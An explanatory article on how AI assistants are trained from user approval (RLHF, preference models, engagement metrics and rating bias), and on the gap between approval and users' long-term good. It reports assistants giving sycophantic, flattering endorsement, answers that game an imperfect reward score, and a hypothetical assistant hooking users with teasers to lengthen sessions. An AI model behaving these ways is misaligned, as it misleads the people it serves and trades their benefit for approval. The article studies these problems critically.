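# Calibrating AI assistants to what users approve of and what is good for them over time

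## How developers shape an assistant's behaviour, and the choice they face

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text piece by piece, trained by their developers to answer questions and carry out requests. That training requires some measure of which answers are better. The easiest measure to collect is immediate approval, a favourable judgement that someone gives during or right after an exchange. Developers can collect these judgements within seconds by showing people two answers and asking which they prefer, or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. It may take weeks or years to become clear whether an answer did the person any good, and usually nobody checks.

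For many requests, the answer users like is also the one that serves them. When the two differ, the developer has to decide what to train for. A developer's *target* is its statement, in words and in measures, of how the assistant should behave and what counts as an improvement. A rough understanding of how training turns human judgements into behaviour helps show what a target can and cannot control.

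### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the web. After that stage, it does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, completes the same words in two sentences and stops. Developers call this further training *post-training*.

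The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into a model they named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good replies to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote others themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies.

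Writing good answers is slow, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In the next step, the contractors therefore compared answers written by the model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

From these pairs OpenAI trained a *preference model* (many papers call it a reward model), a second language model that outputs a single score predicting how much people will like a given answer to a given prompt. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The assistant wrote an answer, the preference model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts, with the preference model judging the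 answers in place of the contractors. A penalty kept the assistant close to its imitation-trained version, because optimising hard for an imperfect score produces answers that score well without being good.

The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it worked very well by the standard of approval. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But each episode of reinforcement learning consisted of only one prompt and one answer, so nothing a user did afterwards could affect the reward.

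### How comparisons become scores

Preference models usually rest on one formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the preference model gives to answers A and B for the prompt. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. A score difference of zero gives a probability of 1/2, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1.

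Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the preference model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

Training uses the formula in reverse, because the developer already has the raters' choices and needs the scores. The training algorithm adjusts the preference model to make those choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed or averaged over all the pairs. With the scores above, this penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores much more than an expected one.

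Training uses only the differences between scores, so no point on the scale marks where an answer becomes good. The preferred answer in a comparison was only judged better than the other one, and as Lambert notes, both may be right or both may be wrong. The score is also a single number that combines warmth, accuracy, length and tact.

The formula doesn't refer to time, though. If raters judged each answer a month later, the same formula would produce a score that predicts those later judgements. Ordinary RLHF has a short horizon because of the data developers use.

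### Written principles and model-generated feedback

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. Some methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. The use of written principles has been the larger change for manner and judgement.

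Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its early version of this method Constitutional AI. The model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles, and an AI then applies the same principles to give feedback that human raters would otherwise give. In January 2026, the company replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic uses this constitution at several stages of training, and Claude generates much of the material: conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions of Claude.

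According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines many reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules of behaviour (the Model Spec) and popular with users. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the assistant behaves. For the newest models, the share of feedback that comes from people rather than other models is not public.

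A developer can state in written principles that the user's longer-term interests count, but the principles don't supply any information about those interests. A model that ranks two answers against a principle works from the text of the conversation, much as a human rater does, and has to guess what happened next.

### What each kind of feedback records

A paid rater typically reads a prompt that someone else wrote and picks the best of several answers. The choice reflects the judgement of an outsider following the developer's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues point out that what a user intended may differ from what the contractor took the prompt to mean. They also asked contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, but later dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

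Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users. Each one records that one person was pleased or displeased enough with one reply to click a button. Side-by-side choices also come from users when a product shows them two replies and has them pick the better one. Each choice records how the user judged one reply relative to the other.

Developers can collect usage data without asking users for an opinion. They can log how long someone stays on a page, whether they close the tab, or whether they ask the same question again. But they have to infer approval from this behaviour. A long session may mean that the assistant was useful or that the problem remained unsolved. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which gives users one of two versions at random and compares the results. The measures OpenAI lists include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

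All of these sources also contain errors, and even without errors, none of them records what happened to the user. Usage logs come closest because they can run for months, but they track only the person's use of the product. A user who stops writing may have solved the problem or given up. Someone would have to ask the user to find out, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation changed what a person did or helped with their original problem. Such follow-up costs money, and its results are sparse and hard to convert into the steady stream of rewards that training needs.

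Developers who train only on immediate feedback rely on the assumption that what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later. This is an empirical assumption, and it could hold for some kinds of request and fail for others. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call a narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia".

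### The user who keeps asking for reassurance

An example from Anderson and colleagues shows how calibrating an assistant to user approval can fail. A user repeatedly asks an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose the other person answers messages a day late and has cancelled a dinner. The assistant replies that they're probably just busy and that there is no need to overthink it. The user feels better and gives a thumbs-up. A week later, the other person is late to reply again, and the user comes back with another question.

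Each of these answers is hard to fault. Busy people do answer late, and a friend might well have offered the same comfort. Over two months, however, the answers together can lead the user to put off considering honestly whether the other person is interested at all. Ratings of single answers don't capture that harm, and nobody rated the series as a whole.

If we apply the earlier scores to this case, with 2.0 for the comforting reply and 1.0 for a gentler kind of candour that mentions the four cancelled plans so far and asks what the user makes of them, then 73% of raters would choose comfort and 27% would choose candour. Reinforcement learning shifts the assistant toward the higher-scoring reply rather than reproducing that split, and only the penalty for straying from the earlier version holds it back. The reply that about three quarters of raters prefer can therefore become the one that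 almost everybody gets every week.

*Sycophancy* is the usual name for agreement, praise or endorsement that an assistant offers because it pleases the user and not because the facts warrant it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used the word for a model's seeking human approval in unwanted ways. It found, for instance, that assistants of that year commented more favourably on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. Anderson and colleagues separate sympathy from endorsement, which makes the idea easier to apply. An assistant can acknowledge that waiting for a reply is miserable without agreeing that the reply is coming.

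By that standard, the first comforting message is probably not sycophantic, because "busy" is a reasonable guess from one late text. By the tenth week, the same sentence goes against most of what the user has reported, so it is now endorsement without grounds. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations treats the tenth week like the first. A developer could therefore remove every sentence that seems sycophantic within a single reply and still serve this user badly.

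### Why coding rarely raises the conflict and advice often does

When someone asks for code or a summary, the purpose is clear, and they can check the result by running the code or comparing the summary with the original. Most of the consequences arrive before or soon after they rate the answer, and a bad answer tends to bring them back with a complaint. Anderson and colleagues, who argue for training on long-term wellbeing, accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarising, coding and retrieval.

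A student who needs to learn programming may be delighted with finished code and learn nothing from it. Denton and colleagues warn that this kind of help can create a false sense of competence. The subject of a request is therefore only a rough guide to whether a user's approval reflects what is good for them. That depends on whether the user, when rating the answer, can already see most of its effects.

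Users usually can't check whether personal advice is good when they receive it, because the results of a decision about a relationship or a job are months away and also depend on other people's choices. The assistant hears only one side of the story, and its answer may change what the user believes, what they decide and how much they rely on it next time. Users often want relief as well as information, and a soothing answer provides that relief at once. People now regularly ask assistants for this kind of advice. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus at the time.

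### The developer's choice

One option is to follow the ratings. Anderson and colleagues argue for a different approach, but they present the case for this one fairly. They say that assistants trained this way are broadly usable and unconfrontational, and do what most users want. An assistant built around long-term wellbeing might come across as intrusive or preachy, and people might abandon it. Another reason to follow the ratings is that the user in the example knows the other person and the assistant doesn't.

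Another option is to aim for the user's longer-term good. Denton and colleagues want alignment research to move in this direction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* takes a similar view, defining helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and rejecting "pleasing the user" as a definition. It also says Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, which limits how far the assistant may substitute its judgement for theirs. A developer who chooses this option has to define what is good for a person, and has very little data to show whether the assistant is promoting it.

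The remaining option is to combine the two, which a developer can do in several ways. It can rely on ratings for coding and give them less weight in advice. It can leave the general assistant as it is and offer a separate mode for people who want to be challenged, as Anderson and colleagues propose. Or it can add both kinds of signal into one reward, but the result then depends heavily on how they are weighted, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days.

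A developer that doesn't explicitly choose a target for its assistant still ends up with one, because the training data will favour some behaviours over others. Ouyang and colleagues reported that they told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the team really cared about. Training for truthfulness and harmlessness directly would have required difficult design decisions, which the team left to future work.

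## The different things "user approval" can mean

A developer that decides to follow its users' approval still has to specify which kind of approval it means. Suppose a writer has asked for blunt criticism and no encouragement in the assistant's settings. She pastes in the opening chapters from the first draft of her novel, and the assistant replies that the first forty pages are repetitive and that most readers would give up before the story starts. Stung, she clicks thumbs-down. A month later, she has cut the forty pages to twelve and is glad the assistant told her.

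Whether she approved of that reply depends on when someone asks her, and about what.

### Six verdicts on one reply

Her *immediate approval* is negative. She may have clicked only because she was hurt, but she may also have a fair complaint, since a reply can be just as blunt and better organised.

The instruction in her settings is a *stated preference*, which is a user's own statement, in a survey, setting or instruction, of what they want from the assistant. It favours the reply. She wrote it calmly, when none of her chapters was being judged, and it covers replies she had not yet seen. That is also a weakness, because she may have been imagining blunt remarks about minor matters such as commas.

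*Revealed preference* is what a user's behaviour suggests they want. Suppose she argues with the assistant for an hour after reading the criticism, stays away for nine days and then returns with a revised chapter. An analyst who measures session length will conclude that she loved the reply, while one who counts daily visits will conclude, until she returns, that it drove her away.

*Reflective endorsement* is the approval a person gives, or would give, after thinking it over with the relevant facts. If she rereads the chapters the next morning and learns that two friends stopped reading at the same page, she might decide that the criticism was right. She might also decide that harsh notes on a first draft tend to make her stop writing, so the bluntness was a mistake even though every note was true.

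Her gladness a month later is a *hindsight rating*, a judgement made after the consequences have arrived or someone has simulated them. She now knows more than she could have learned by reflecting, but the outcome she is judging depends partly on luck. If an agent had just rejected the shorter version, she might regret taking sound advice. Acting on the advice may also have changed how she judges it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the alternative less after rejecting it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Someone who has spent a month cutting pages has a motive to believe the pages needed cutting, which complicates training on hindsight ratings.

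The last kind is approval of how the assistant treats her in general. She can dislike this reply and still approve of an assistant that gives such replies to people who have asked for them. She can also be glad of the criticism but object when she learns that the assistant's policy is to ignore her thumbs-downs. Unlike a stated preference, this is a judgment of the treatment she has actually had, including what the assistant does when her instructions and her reactions disagree. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the assistant's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters. A user who picks the coach approves in advance of some replies she won't enjoy.

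| Kind of approval | The writer's verdict | What a developer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Against | The rating itself, from users who click |
| Stated preference | For | Settings, instructions and survey answers |
| Revealed preference | Mixed | The behaviour, but the preference only by inference |
| Reflective endorsement | Open | A second answer, if someone asks again after a pause and supplies the facts |
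| Hindsight rating | For | A later answer, if someone contacts her, or a judgement of simulated consequences |
| Approval of general treatment | Probably for | Her choice of role, and her answers about the assistant after weeks of use |

The developer already has data on both sides of one of these conflicts. The writer's instruction and her thumbs-down are stored in the same account, so an analyst could count how often users mark down replies that did what their settings asked. If the preference model learns from the thumbs-down and gives the instruction little weight, the assistant becomes gentler with the next writer who asks for bluntness. The developer has no such record of the other conflict, because the account doesn't show that she was later glad of a reply she had marked down.

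Users' later judgments don't always match the preference they stated. Another writer might ask for blunt feedback, feel proud of taking it well, give a thumbs-up and then abandon the book. The ratings that are easy to collect are also biased, partly because only some users choose to give them.

### Why a developer might follow preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a family of views about the aims of AI "preferentist". For a single user, the view is that an AI system is aligned with the user when it acts to satisfy that user's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this view, but there is a good case for it.

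Part of the case is that the writer knows more about her situation than the assistant or its developer does. She knows whether she is writing for publication or for her grandchildren, and whether a harsh note two years ago stopped her working for six months. The assistant has only what she has typed. The developer knows even less, and has to choose one policy for people whose circumstances it will never learn.

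The other part would hold even if the developer knew better than users what is good for them. A company that trains its assistant toward its own idea of a good life applies that idea to many people who never agreed to it. Users can also correct a mistaken guess about their preferences by saying so. A user who thinks the developer has misjudged what is good for her has no such remedy, because the developer may count her complaint as part of the problem.

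Even critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward learned from preferences can work well for some tasks, such as buying groceries, planning travel or doing mathematics homework, where people usually know how they want to balance cost against quality or correctness against length.

However, the case for deferring to the user doesn't settle which of her verdicts to follow. The writer's request for bluntness is also a preference, and a developer that softens the assistant because of her thumbs-down overrides it. The case also gives little support to ratings from paid contractors, who follow the developer's instructions rather than rating by what they themselves want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF already trains toward norms for a role, even when developers describe it as training on human preferences.

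### When the user lacks the facts

People often want things because they have made a mistake. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, that milk will be hard for him to digest and that clear fluids would help. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of his own body and situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

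The wording is slightly odd because a fully informed version of our writer would already know what was wrong with the draft and have no use for criticism, but she would want the actual writer, who doesn't know, to hear it.

This gives the preferentist a good reply to the charge that preferences are uninformed. The user remains the authority, but the assistant aims at what she would prefer if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe AI research along these lines and add that a system might also infer what people would come to want if they thought harder about their values. Whether such a preference also determines what is *good* for her is a question for theories of wellbeing.

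Nobody can ask Lonnie-Plus what he wants, so someone has to guess what the informed user would want. A developer's guess will tend to resemble the developer's own values, which preferentists hoped to avoid imposing on users. The problem is smaller when the missing fact is specific and the assistant can state it. If the assistant tells Lonnie that milk will make him feel worse, whatever he then orders is an informed preference. The problem is harder when the user can learn the fact only through experience, such as what it is like to spend a month cutting one's own chapters.

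### When preferences change

The writer asked for bluntness on a quiet Sunday, then punished it within a minute of reading the reply. Kanwal and Tran review a large literature on reversals like this. People plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it is near. Hunger and other bodily states also change how impatient people are. If preferences shift this easily, it is unclear which ones a developer should satisfy.

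One reply is that many apparent reversals involve no contradiction. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The thumbs-down may reflect a short-term want for relief, while the setting reflects her goal of writing a better book and perhaps her idea of herself as someone who can take criticism. She can hold all of these at once, and her goal can stay the same while her mood changes. The developer needs to find out which layer a given signal reflects.

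Another reply is that the user had a stable preference all along and is gradually learning what it is, so her later judgement is a better estimate of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for some cases, but they argue that it fails when the values themselves have changed, whether through drift, deliberate decision or adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

Suppose that after a year of gentle replies the writer no longer wants any criticism, and says so sincerely when someone asks her carefully. Her new preference is no better informed than the old one, and an assistant that satisfies it gains her approval because of a change it may have caused. Averaging her earlier and later preferences doesn't solve the problem, since the developer would have no obvious way to justify the weight given to each period.

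Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore drop preferences as the target and propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it is unsure what the person wants, and doesn't assume a preference from one setting holds in another. It leaves hard choices to the person and helps them make informed decisions. It recognises that the person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects the interests of other people.

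This comes close to the sixth kind of approval, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should settle the standard collectively, so an individual user's approval doesn't decide it. A preferentist can reply that any standard must come from somebody's judgements, and that a user who can reject the assistant's manner has a protection that a collective standard may not give her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still leave room for individual preferences, because a good assistant has to learn what each user wants. In the writer's case, both positions probably recommend honouring her setting and letting her change it.

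### When people reject their own desires

People have some desires they would rather not have. The standard philosophical treatment is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt's example, as summarised in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, is a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to know what craving a drug feels like. She wants to have the craving, but she doesn't want it to make her take the drug.

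When someone wants a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls that a second-order volition. His unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it, but wants a different desire to move him. In the passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, freedom of the will consists in bringing one's will into line with one's second-order volitions, and the addict lacks it. Frankfurt calls a being with no second-order volitions a wanton. It acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.

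The writer is in a milder version of the addict's position. She wants to hear that her chapters are wonderful, but she also wants the feedback not to depend on that desire. When she clicks thumbs-down, she acts on the first desire, and a developer that trains on the click teaches the assistant to satisfy a desire she has tried to disown. Training on clicks alone in effect treats every user as a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on.

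The best reply is that second-order desires can be mistaken like any others. The writer may have picked up her taste for bluntness in a workshop where people mistook cruelty for seriousness. Someone with an eating disorder may fully endorse the wish to fast and disown the hunger, and in that case the hunger is the better guide. A developer also can't see which desires a user disowns, and it would be convenient to attribute any unwelcome rating to one of them. The developer has much better grounds for discounting a desire when the user has disowned it in writing, as the writer did in her settings.

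### The Kleinberg model: two selves sharing control

Even a developer who cares only about the user's benefit can misjudge what the user wants by inferring it from behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this with a mathematical model of a media feed in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They start with the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of chips. The well-meaning host refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away.

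In the model, a user has an impulsive self, "system 1", and a deliberate one, "system 2". The user consumes items one after another. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 also decides whether to open the platform at all, and it knows that it may get stuck there. Four numbers describe the situation:

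- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W on balance. In the second, system 2 has finished but system 1 keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average. These items give system 2 nothing and cost W each. Adding the phases gives the expected length and the expected value of a session:

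length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, system 2 stays away and both figures are zero.

We can apply the model to an assistant by treating each item as one exchange about the writer's manuscript. Let v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.75. She then wants four exchanges on average, each with a net value of 2, so a session with no moreishness is worth 8 to her. Suppose the developer tests a series of versions, each ending a larger share of its replies with a teaser, such as an offer to reveal one more weakness in chapter two. The teasers raise p and change nothing else.

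| Moreishness (p) | Average exchanges per session | Value to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 8/9 (about 0.89) | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stops coming) | 0 |

At each step down to the fourth row, an A/B test on session length shows an improvement, but the value of a session falls from 8 to zero as usage triples. With slightly more moreishness, she quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero value.

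The developer can't tell from session length which kind of change they have made. An average of eight exchanges could mean that p is 0.8 and the session is worth 4. It could also mean that the assistant has become more useful, so that q is 0.875, p is zero and the session is worth 16. Or it could mean that the assistant gives less help in each exchange, so that v drops to 1.5 while q is 0.875 and p is zero, and the session is again worth 4. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this last case to a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

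A more moreish assistant isn't always worse, because lively writing may hook system 1 and also please system 2. Suppose v in the example rises with p, from 3 toward 4. The best version for the writer then has p = 0.5 and is worth 9, compared with 8 for the version with no hook. A developer that maximises session length would still raise p to about 0.92, where the writer averages nearly sixteen exchanges and gets nothing from them.

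According to the paper, usage can be a good proxy for value when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, because maximising engagement then comes close to maximising value. Developers can look for signs that these conditions fail. They can survey users after sessions to check whether longer ones leave people more satisfied, and ask how long people meant to stay. They can also track how many people come back, because sessions that get longer while fewer people return suggest moreishness.

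The model by Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, which philosophers dispute. It therefore gives no value to any pleasure system 1 takes in the extra exchanges. Someone who thinks an idle, enjoyable hour is worth something would calculate a smaller loss from the same numbers. The model also assumes that the user never changes, so it can't represent the writer who gradually loses her taste for criticism.

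### The Milli experiment: an engagement feed against a stated-preference feed

The best-known comparison of usage with stated wants comes from social media. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, including replies, retweets and time spent viewing them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said of each whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

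In its own A/B tests, Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. Milli and colleagues found that people barely preferred the engagement-based feed's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation here is the typical spread of answers within the chronological feed). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

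The researchers then built a third feed from the same material. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's top ten. Compared with the engagement feed, this feed was less angry and less partisan, and people felt happier reading it. These results are more informative than the fact that people liked the feed, since their own answers selected the tweets.

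But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's *own* side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore replace one problem with another. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility toward the other side also fell, without pushing readers further toward their own side. The experiment is a weak guide to a full stated-preference feed, though, because there were only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. It also captured a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether people would still endorse their answers a month later.

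More recent work suggests that it matters a lot which behaviour a developer treats as a preference. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users in the autumn of 2024, using a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Users tended to follow accounts whose posts matched the values the users said they held, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts were slightly negatively correlated with those values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and a replication found a small positive correlation for Republicans.

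People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies barely matched those values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. They haven't tested that explanation causally, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 149 people. If assistants work in a similar way, the hour our writer spent arguing with her critic is poor evidence that she wanted more of it, and copying the criticism into her notes would have been better evidence.

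## Why user approval is hard to measure

Most users never rate a reply, so the writer's thumbs-down was unusual. Even a developer that has decided to follow only immediate approval has to use a small, unrepresentative set of clicks to estimate how many users approved.

### Few users rate, and they aren't typical

About 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a Love reaction, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that programmers rated 0.6% of turns by Cider Chat, a coding assistant. Asking users directly for ratings helps somewhat. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, asks for one to five stars each time it stops work, and *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings for about 5% of interactions.

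These rates would be fine if chance decided who clicked, since 0.1% of a large product's messages is still a lot of messages. The trouble is that satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates. Let p be the true share of satisfied users, a the share of satisfied users who rate, and b the share of dissatisfied users who rate. If everyone who rates does so honestly, the share of thumbs-up among all ratings is:

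measured share = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose an assistant satisfies the user in 60% of exchanges, and users rate 1% of the exchanges that satisfy them and 4% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 exchanges, 6,000 satisfy the user and produce 60 thumbs-up, while the other 4,000 produce 160 thumbs-down. The developer sees an approval rate of 60 out of 220, or 27%. Now suppose a new version satisfies the user in only 55% of exchanges, but users rate satisfying and unsatisfying exchanges equally often. Its measured approval is 55%, about double the old version's, although 500 more exchanges in every 10,000 leave the user dissatisfied.

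If a and b had stayed the same, the measured share would still have been far too low, but it would have ranked the two versions correctly. The rates can change when a developer moves a button or starts asking everyone for a rating. A randomised A/B test guards against that, because both groups see the same buttons, but the replies themselves can still change how willing people are to click. A warmer, more apologetic assistant might disappoint just as many people but make fewer of them willing to say so.

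The developer can't work out p, the share of satisfied users, from the clicks alone. The same 60 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down would appear if 80% of users were satisfied and ratings came from 0.75% of satisfied users and 8% of the others. They would also appear if 27% were satisfied and 2.2% of each group rated. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this problem in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took a public set of model answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and generated biased thumbs from them. The plain average of the thumbs differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction with vague assumptions about rating rates was still off by 22 to 33 points, but one that started with rough knowledge of those rates was off by 4 to 13.

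They seem too hopeful in thinking that an operator can get that knowledge from the feedback channel. The channel shows the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which depends on both how satisfied people are and how readily they click. They also cite a deployed system whose measured quality was 34% when its true quality was 83%, but their source is an earlier filing on their own method.

Developers can't assume that most ratings will be complaints. The average OpenHands rating was 4.07 stars out of 5. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate both very good and very bad exchanges. *Working with AI* (2025), which used thumbs ratings from Microsoft's Copilot, notes that people who do some kinds of work may be harsher critics than others. Ratings also depend on what the product asks for. According to *Human-AI Interaction Design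 Standards* (2025), Apple advises designers to let people flag bad results without also asking them to praise good ones. An assistant built that way collects no praise, so its measured share of positive ratings is zero however good it is, and the developer can only track complaints.

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues checked whether rated sessions differed from unrated ones. Across 15 features, such as the user's mood and the agent's mistakes, the only sizeable difference was that users who gave ratings had sent more messages. This is mildly reassuring, though users can have different opinions of sessions that look alike in a log.

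### What a single rating refers to

A thumbs-down doesn't identify what the user disliked. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and the assistant correctly says yes. She may click thumbs-down because she dislikes the law, the tone of the reply, an error in its second paragraph, or the twenty minutes of confusion before it. In each case, the developer attaches the click to the last message.

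Satisfaction ratings can also be a poor guide to whether the assistant did the job. *GAUGE* (2026) had three annotators rate how satisfying 150 conversations were, in which AI agents carried out tasks for simulated users. The annotators agreed well with one another, but their ratings were almost no help in telling whether the agent had completed the task (the correlation was −0.15). They were rating something consistent, perhaps courtesy or fluency, but a developer who took it for task success would have been wrong. A separate check on whether the agent had resolved the task within its rules was a much better guide. Among conversations that passed this check, the agent had failed the task in 20%, compared with 40% of all conversations.

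A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also rates a single reply without comparing it to alternatives. The tenant never saw a reply that gave the same bad news and then told her which deductions she could dispute. Asking users to choose between two replies provides a comparison, but it doesn't show whether the one they prefer is any good.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site, compare answers from two unnamed models. They can judge the answers against each other, by picking one or calling a tie, or judge their quality directly, by saying that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests whether people's standards change by analysing 1.26 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

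When visitors compared the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. One explanation is that voters reject both answers when even the better one falls below some threshold. A higher threshold, or more critical reading, would then produce more rejections without changing which answer is better. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

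The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. It also contains no prompt text, only tags for language, topic and difficulty, so people may have been asking harder questions in ways the tags miss. But the pattern appears in every major language and for nearly every model the researchers could follow, so the most likely explanation is a change in the people voting.

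A developer whose thumbs-up rate stays flat for a year may still have improved its assistant a great deal. Across the whole site, "both are bad" votes were 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end. Over the same period, the models improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023.

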